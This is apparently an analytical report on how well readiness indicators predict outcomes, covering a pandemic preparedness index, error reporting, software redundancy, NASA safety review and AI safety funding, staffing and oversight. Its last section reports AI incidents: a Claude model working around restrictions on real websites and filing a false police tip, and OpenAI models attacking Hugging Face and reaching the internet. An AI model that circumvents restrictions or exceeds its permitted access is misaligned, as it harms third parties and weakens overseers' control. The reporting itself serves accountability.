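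| Following international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Overall score | | 83.5 (1st) | 54.0 (joint 35th) |

"Risk environment" covers background conditions such as how well the government works, how much poverty there is and whether the roads and power supply are adequate. New Zealand came close to the United States' score only in this category, which the experts gave the lowest weight. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* notes that New Zealand went on to have fewer deaths than in a normal year.

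Cameron and colleagues concluded that no country, including those with the highest scores, was fully prepared. The average score was 40.2 out of 100.

### The first results

Researchers began comparing the scores with COVID-19 deaths within months. Abbey and colleagues studied the mostly rich countries of the OECD and stated their conclusion in the title of their 2020 paper, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that the index failed most published tests. In several of them, countries with higher scores had more deaths.

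Part of the explanation is that better-prepared countries count more of their deaths. A country with few laboratories will miss many COVID-19 deaths, much as countries with poor surveillance missed most of their smallpox cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that countries with higher scores reported their deaths more completely. Higher-scoring countries also tend to be richer, and so to have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill.

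The relationship between scores and deaths also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, where +1 means deaths rise in perfect step with scores and −1 means they fall in perfect step. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. A likely reason is that the virus first struck western countries with high scores and only reached much of central and eastern Europe in force in autumn 2020. A comparison made in June 2020 therefore included many countries that had mostly not yet faced the virus.

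### Trust

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) tried to remove some of these distortions. Their *Lancet* study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. They used estimates of all infections instead of reported cases and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, since preventing infections and treating patients are different tasks.

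The researchers first adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change. For infections, these included season, altitude, income and population density. For the share of infected people who died, they included age, body weight, smoking and air pollution. Age alone accounted for 47% of the variation in that share.

Bollyky and colleagues then tested 28 features that governments might be able to influence. Neither the index nor any of its six categories had a meaningful link with infections or with the share of infected people who died. The same was true of the World Health Organization's own readiness assessments. Countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government, and especially if more people said that most others can be trusted. Assuming that trust was the cause, the researchers calculated that there would have been 13% fewer infections worldwide if every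 country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer (range 24% to 51%) if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people.

Trust had no link with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and inequality, which might be the real cause of their lower infection rates. Some of the trust surveys were conducted during the pandemic, so in some countries people may have trusted the government because it was coping well. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

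The infection estimates are also rough. They range from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, and the true Afghan figure could plausibly have been half that. Casey's *Covid-19* (2023) offers some reassurance, as it found that both kinds of trust were associated with fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, where the data are better.

### Counting deaths differently

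Bollyky and colleagues had not compared deaths per head, which is what most people would want a readiness score to predict. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did so for 183 countries. To allow for under-reporting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. To allow for age, they worked out how many people each country would have lost if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age:

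ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × number of people)

A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as its age structure would predict at American death rates.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11, which could easily be due to chance. After the adjustment, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. With income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The main analysis used the second edition of the index, which came out almost two years into the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

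The United States and South Africa show how much the choice of measure matters. The table uses official death counts and the same excess-death estimates as Ledesma and colleagues, for 2020 and 2021 combined. Its last row adjusts for age more crudely than they do, by dividing excess deaths by the number of people aged 65 or over.

| | United States | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index score, 2019 | 83.5 | 54.8 |
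| Reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people | About 250 | About 150 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | About 340 | About 500 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people aged 65 or over | About 2,000 | About 8,400 |

The United States had a higher readiness score than South Africa, and South Africa's death rate was about four times as high when measured by excess deaths and adjusted for age. By reported deaths alone, the United States did considerably worse. However, South Africa's excess deaths were more than three times its reported deaths, and only about 6% of its people are 65 or over, compared with 17% of Americans.

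Ledesma and colleagues' result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. They used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between scores and deaths disappeared. Many countries with low scores do not register most deaths, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's.

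Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths, and they cite post-mortem studies in Africa that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as governments had reported. This is reasonable, but a model can also rely too little on reported deaths. If it predicts more deaths wherever health systems are weak, its estimates will partly agree with the index because of that assumption. Two members of the study team had also helped lead the index, and two more had sat on its expert panel.

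The early association between preparation and more deaths therefore came mostly from differences in counting, age and timing. It is still unclear whether the index had any predictive value worldwide. Even a correlation of −0.39 means that the scores account for only about 15% of the variation in deaths. In the same data, a single rating of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for 36%. The risk environment was also the only category associated with fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates. However, Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between government effectiveness and either of their outcomes.

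### Having a capacity and using it

Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of each country's resources and plans, not a forecast of how it would act in a crisis. In 2020 the United States did not always use the capacity it had.

The United States had the world's highest score for detecting outbreaks. But many of the test kits the government sent to laboratories in early February 2020 had a faulty component, and federal rules kept most laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. South Korea scored slightly lower on detection but approved a commercial test on 4 February. Ledesma and colleagues also blame conflicting public messages and differing state strategies. They ranked the United States only 41st among 57 rich countries on their age-adjusted measure of deaths.

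Experts can also be wrong about which actions will help. Countries lost points on the index for restricting trade or travel during outbreaks, because international health rules discourage it. New Zealand and Australia closed their borders in March 2020 and had some of the lowest death rates in the world.

### Documents and practice

Relying on public documents made the index transparent and spared officials another questionnaire. But countries got no credit for plans they kept secret or never put online, and full credit for some plans that nobody had tried. The Economist Intelligence Unit invited all 195 governments to check their results, but only 16 replied. Scorecards that grade AI companies on safety have a similar weakness because they depend heavily on what the companies publish.

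Cameron and colleagues acknowledged that their method couldn't measure how long a country takes to respond after identifying an emergency. Smallpox staff had tracked nearly the same thing in the 1970s. The index did include a question about rehearsals, and 85% of countries showed no evidence of having recently completed a biological threat exercise with the World Health Organization.

In Ledesma and colleagues' data, rehearsals predicted deaths slightly less well than emergency planning did, with a correlation of −0.12 compared with −0.27. This is weak evidence against rehearsals as an indicator, because few countries had held an exercise and the index recorded only whether one had happened, not how well it went.

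### Averages and weak links

A country's overall score on the index can hide a serious weakness, just as a spacecraft's average readiness level can. The United States ranked first overall despite ranking 175th on access to healthcare. Access to healthcare made up 18.4% of a category that counted for 16.7% of the overall score, so a country that scored zero on it would have lost only about three points out of 100.

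Ranking countries by their worst category would still have put the United States first. Its lowest score was 73.8, for the health system, and every other country scored lower than that in at least one category. The weaknesses that mattered were more specific than a whole category. A faulty component in a test kit was enough to delay detection, the category in which the United States scored 98.2.

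Someone assessing readiness could instead list the steps that must all work, such as developing a test, producing it in bulk and getting results to doctors, and ask when anyone last tried each one under pressure. This would be harder to turn into a ranking, because the critical steps differ between diseases.

### Later editions

The second edition of the GHS Index, published in 2021, had 171 questions. The index's website lists new or revised questions on expanding testing, financing, communicating risk and countering misinformation. The United States came first again, though its score fell to 75.9. NTI noted that many countries had set up laboratories and built other new capacities during the pandemic, which the 2019 scores could not have included.

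The latest version covers only Africa. NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026) reports that scores have risen by at least one point in 52 of 54 countries since 2021, but no country is adequately prepared, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026). A laboratory can keep its points for some time after it loses the money to pay its staff, and the GHS Index team warns that the scores, based on data collected between June 2025 and January 2026, may not fully reflect recent cuts in American and European aid.

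Health officials in many countries now also time their responses to real outbreaks. They aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day and complete the first steps of a response within another seven, a target called 7-1-7 that public health experts proposed in 2021. Small outbreaks are common enough to provide regular data, and a country can't meet the target with documents alone. Nobody yet knows whether countries that respond quickly to small outbreaks will also do well in the next pandemic.

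## Error reporting, redundancy and independent review in organisations

The health security index counted plans and laboratories, which revealed little about how well people would use them. Researchers who study hospitals, airlines, software and spacecraft have looked more closely at how people work. They often recommend that staff report errors freely, that important parts have backups, and that outsiders check the results. An observer who only counts reports, backups or reviews can still be misled.

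### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) tested the expectation that well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about how each unit worked.

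The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. The rate was higher in units whose staff thought well of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and of the unit's performance (0.76). Edmondson adjusted for how sick the patients were, in case better-led units had sicker ones, and the link became slightly stronger.

She concluded that staff in those units were probably more willing to admit mistakes. The manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

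The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew of only because someone had volunteered them, but only 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. That fits Edmondson's explanation, since a nurse can keep quiet about a mistake but can't easily remove it from a chart. With eight units, though, the difference could be due to chance.

The number of reported errors equals the number made multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The first will report 16 and the second four, so the safer unit will look four times as dangerous. Edmondson accepts that her data can't show whether the open units really made fewer errors.

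### Incidents and deaths on airlines

Airlines allow a different test, because nobody can hide a fatal crash. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compares major American airlines by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. This chance is V/N, where N is the number of flights and V is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight. A crash that kills every passenger adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth adds 0.2.

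| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures, 1990 to March 1996 | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines that recorded more incidents and accidents had slightly lower death rates. Greater candour doesn't fit the pattern as an explanation. An airline has some choice about recording a minor incident but almost none about recording a serious accident, so candour should affect the figures for minor incidents most, yet the link with death rates is weakest for those incidents.

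From 1987 to 1996, the large, long-established airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million domestic flights, and Barnett and Wang found that luck could plausibly account for the differences between their safety records. USAir's death rate was about five times its rivals' in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. No indicator can predict differences that are mostly luck, so the study doesn't support ranking airlines by their incidents, but it can't show that incident reports are useless either.

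### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood what air traffic controllers had cleared them to do. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts read each report, phone the sender if anything is unclear, and remove the names. They warn whoever can fix the hazard and add many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

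The FAA does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as it was not a crime or an accident and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report their mistakes. It also means that the number of reports depends partly on how much pilots fear a penalty, so nobody can use that number to calculate how often mistakes happen.

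### Better measures of candour

An observer can tell whether a high number of error reports reflects frequent errors or candid staff by finding some errors independently of those reports. Suppose reviewers read a unit's charts and find 40 errors, 24 of which staff had already reported. Staff then seem to report about 60% of errors. If they reported 60 in total, the true number was about 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100.

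This calculation assumes that staff are as likely to report errors that reviewers miss as errors that reviewers find. If obvious errors are easier for both groups to notice, staff report less than 60% of all errors and the true total is above 100. Keja used similar reasoning to estimate smallpox cases on Java, using babies' scars instead of charts.

An observer could also measure how long it takes for news of each problem to get from the person who first noticed it to everyone who faced the same danger. United's crew noticed the problem six weeks before the TWA crash, so a system that took two months to spread warnings would have reached TWA's crew too late.

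Reports also have to lead to changes. Observers followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. The nurses worked around 93% of the problems they met, for example by borrowing missing supplies from the next unit, and told someone who might be able to fix the cause in only 7% of cases. An organisation could track the share of reports that led it to change something, and check that a sample of those changes were real.

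To find out how an organisation treats people who report problems, an observer could check how many of them had been promoted or had left two years later, and compare the figures with those for similar colleagues. Surveys are a weaker substitute. When Edmondson asked staff whether their unit held mistakes against them, the answers had no statistically significant link with the error rate.

These measures avoid the main fault of raw counts, but none of these studies tested whether they predict success.

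### Programs that fail together

In theory, backups that fail independently are extremely effective. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed using them in software. Several people would separately write the same program, and the system would run all the versions and use the answer that most versions gave.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar signals whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those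 of a program they already trusted.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Different students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so the students had not all picked them up from the same teacher.

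The average single program failed about 700 times in a million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that voting among three programs chosen at random, with at least two needed to agree on the right answer, would still have cut this to about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

The students' programs were short (about 1,000 lines at most), and the researchers warned that other problems might give different results. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. It is also hard to prove that versions are independent when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software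 Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

Language models have now made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with the idea again. Programs written by a single model may well share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

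Anyone relying on several safeguards could make the same comparison by testing them all on the same difficult cases, counting how often two or more failed together, and dividing by the number expected if the failures were independent. The ratio was about ten for the students' programs. A high ratio is direct evidence of common-cause failures, which make extra approaches less valuable.

### When backups cause trouble

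Backups also make a system more complicated, because something has to detect a failure and switch over. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that this complexity can itself cause failures. He also describes the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up soon after launch in 1996. Its guidance computer and the backup ran the same software, and both shut down when the software produced a number too large to handle.

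People can undermine backups too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan gives Sagan's reasons in *How a System Backfires*: each extra guard might be working for the attackers, guards may pay less attention if they expect a colleague to notice trouble, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

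If each guard had an independent 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 about an 18% chance. But Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a traitor would do less damage in a larger force. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while one among 20 probably wouldn't be.

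Bunn also points out that nobody had public data on how strong Sagan's effects were, and that the results depend heavily on the model. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points, so six guards have no chance of stopping it. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, six guards together have about a 91% chance.

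Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three effects and found that traitors could cause a larger guard force to reduce security. Inattention made this worse, but overconfidence did not directly cause it. Because the simulation relied on assumed behaviour, it can't show how real guards behave. Bunn recommends collecting data from mock attacks. Other organisations could similarly plant harmless errors and record how often a second checker catches what the first one missed.

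### Safety staff without authority

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

NASA had staff whose job was to catch safety problems, but no witness mentioned them in many hours of testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Nobody had invited them to the teleconference about the boosters on the evening before the launch. At the Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another a tenth.

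NASA's records contained a clear warning, but nobody had analysed the trend. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring trouble in this type of joint, but more than half of the next 16 did, including Challenger's last. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring Marshall to report most such problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. In 1985 project staff told a senior official that leak-testing the joints at a higher pressure would reduce the damage, when the test had probably been causing it by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings.

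The commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, and NASA set up an office that July. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch, and another seven astronauts died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the safety office had never had direct authority, and safety staff across the agency still depended on other programmes for funding.

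Reviewers had warned NASA about this repeatedly.

| Year | Reviewer | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office | Safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw |
| 1996 | Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Handing more shuttle work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks |
| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | Safety staff were not independent enough, and managers used past success to justify more risk |
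| 2002 | Space Shuttle Competitive Source Task Force | NASA had no truly independent safety function that could halt a critical part of a mission |

The number of reviews was a misleading sign that NASA was doing well. It would have been more useful to ask how many of the reviewers' main recommendations NASA had carried out, who paid the safety staff, and when those staff had last stopped a launch. The same questions apply to outside assessors at AI companies. Reviewers who cannot stop work can still have influence by publishing their criticism, as the polio programme's monitoring board does.

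These inquiries can't show how often weak review leads to disaster, because investigators study an organisation this closely only after something has gone wrong. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, despite having many of the same weaknesses.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear companies realised that another accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

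In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they would have generated at full power all year. That share rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO's president said in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by then usually went a full year without an automatic shutdown.

Peer inspection is only one possible explanation. The government's nuclear regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and stationed inspectors at the plants. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in 1980, and companies closed some of the worst performers, which raised the average. Most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when many states were opening their electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram later linked competition and consolidated ownership to a 10% rise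 in reactors' output. Every American nuclear company joined INPO, so researchers have no uninspected group for comparison.

More output and fewer shutdowns don't prove that a serious accident has become less likely. In 2002, after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been inspecting the industry for more than 20 years, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

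A better test might compare safety with security at the same plants. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* notes that nuclear operators routinely share lessons from safety incidents through international organisations, but have nothing comparable for security. If shared learning matters, safety should have improved faster than security. Much of the security data is secret, so this would be hard for outsiders to check.

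### From running a system to solving a problem

Researchers disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because their parts interact unpredictably and leave people little time to respond. Others studied organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had accidents, and concluded that good design and management could compensate for human mistakes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the second group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

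Both sides mostly study people who run systems that already work. A nurse who gives the wrong drug has clearly made an error, but a scientist whose experiment fails may have done nothing wrong. Unreported errors are therefore harder to count in research, though an observer can still check whether scientists disclose failed experiments and correct mistaken results.

Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a trusted program to compare the others with, but no such reference exists for an unsolved problem. Similarly, inspectors can compare a nuclear plant with the best plants in the industry, but reviewers of a new field may share the false assumption that is preventing progress.

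In the smallpox campaign, outside laboratories found the bad vaccine and staff published their setbacks, which suggests that these practices can also help people who are still working out how to solve a problem. Researchers could get stronger evidence by following many groups working on similar unsolved problems, recording how each handles errors and criticism before anyone knows the results, and then seeing which succeed.

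## AI alignment: money, people and institutions

Alignment is an unsolved problem, so nobody can yet say which methods or organisations will succeed. An observer can still track how much money and how many people the work gets, how AI companies handle their mistakes, who checks them and whether they keep their promises. Most of the available figures are rough, and many come from the companies themselves.

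### Spending

Michael Dickens writes that work to make AI models more powerful gets more than 100 times as much investment as AI safety. He gives no source, but similar claims have circulated for years. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that people had spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI and billions on making AI more powerful, which implies a ratio of at least 40 to 1.

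Donations are the easiest part of AI safety spending to find, and *Field Building Analysis* puts them at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. That estimate excludes spending by companies and governments.

For capabilities, Stanford University's AI Index reports that companies worldwide invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, but this figure includes mergers and investment in firms that only build products on other companies' models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing power for research, roughly 40 times all donations for safety.

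The table shows how much the ratio changes. It is based on guesses that the leading developers together spent $15 billion on research in 2024 and that a broad definition of safety work covers 3,000 people who cost $300,000 each.

| What counts as safety spending | Ratio if capabilities means all corporate AI investment | Ratio if it means only the leading developers' research |
| --- | --- | --- |
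| Donations ($0.12bn) | 2,100 | 125 |
| 3,000 people ($0.9bn) | 280 | 17 |
| 3,000 people and a tenth of the developers' research ($2.4bn) | 104 | 6 |

The last row matters because some research serves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell, so a company can count the work as safety while a critic counts it as capabilities. "More than 100 times" is therefore a large exaggeration if safety is defined broadly, though it is fair under a narrow definition.

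Even a correct ratio would be a weak indicator, as the budgets for malaria and smallpox were. Capabilities research may also need far more computing power than alignment research. A ratio calculated the same way every year would at least show whether alignment was falling further behind, but no company publishes the figures needed to calculate it.

Donations seem to be growing. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than half of what the field received from donors in 2024, although the commitments may cover several years.

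Governments have started to pay for alignment research too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, but some of the growth came from OpenAI and Microsoft, so the total isn't all public money. The fund had also chosen its first 60 projects by then. These could include many different approaches, which would be valuable if they don't all depend on the same assumption.

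### People

*Safety Research & Resources* estimates that the AI safety workforce grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, at more than 70 organisations. About 600 of the 2025 workers did technical work, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. On these figures, annual growth slowed from about 60% in 2023 to about 20% in 2025. The slowdown may not be real, because a mid-year count misses organisations that start later that year.

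The bigger flaw is that this is a count of people at organisations that focus on safety. It includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI, and it leaves out academics who work on alignment without using the label. A university centre listed with ten people replied that it had about 18. Other entries may be too high. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very capable AI. *Safety Research & Resources* also cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, which includes researchers at the big companies and in universities.

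Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI models now do some of the research. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If models speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, headcounts will understate the gap between the two.

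Companies rarely disclose how many staff or how much computing power they give to alignment. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

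That promise would have looked like an excellent input indicator in 2023, but only insiders knew how much computing power the team was actually using. This is easier to fix than most of the problems here. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff have already examined Anthropic's internal data on headcount, AI use and computing power for training. An outsider with that kind of access could publish the share that goes to alignment each year, using the same definition, without revealing the total.

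### Reporting mistakes

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

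In one case in July, a small version of Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The number of incidents Anthropic disclosed is a poor measure of how safe its models are, because the most open groups can report the most errors, as Edmondson found in hospital units. The delay is more informative. Smallpox staff aimed to discover three-quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case, and they had to search on foot. An AI company can log everything its models do, so a delay of two months suggests that nobody was reading the relevant logs, or that whoever read them did not report what they found.

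OpenAI has had incidents too. In summer 2026, its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later disclosed separate incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during outsiders' cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the model could do. In a test by the security company Irregular, the model was supposed to have no internet access.

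A test can cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent, and an assessor can itself become a weak point. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Companies have some reason to be careful about what they let assessors take away.

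Nobody outside the companies can say what share of incidents these disclosures cover. An independent reviewer could estimate it with the method used for hospital charts, by searching the logs for incidents and checking how many the company had already found. METR may soon be able to do this at OpenAI. It plans to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed. The share they missed would be one of the most useful figures to publish about a frontier developer.

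The law now requires AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with both.

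These duties cover severe events. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A false tip that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. Unintended actions on websites are comparable to the refinery leaks that Hopkins advised managers to count, but reporting them is still mostly voluntary. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, so it is too early to identify a trend.

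### Staff who raise concerns

Also on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

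The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to make an assessment more accurate. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was or whether OpenAI would have responded as harshly to a similar breach on another subject. Whatever motivated the dismissals, the remaining staff now have a reason to say less to assessors.

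California's law might not have protected them. It bars companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside assessors such as METR.

Dickens adds that AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, make staff sign agreements not to criticise them. Both companies used such clauses in departure agreements, but after this became public in 2024, they said they would release most or all former employees from them. What later happens to staff who raise concerns would be a better measure of candour, but three dismissals are too few to calculate a rate.

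### Outside assessors

Until recently, a company usually let outsiders test a nearly finished model shortly before release. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator, answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also reveal little about a company's monitoring or how models behave when its own staff use them.

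Assessors also needed written approval before publishing, according to extracts from OpenAI's contracts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give assessors access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise soon after. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

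| Assessor | Team and period | Subject | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can remove confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
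| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models OpenAI has not released |
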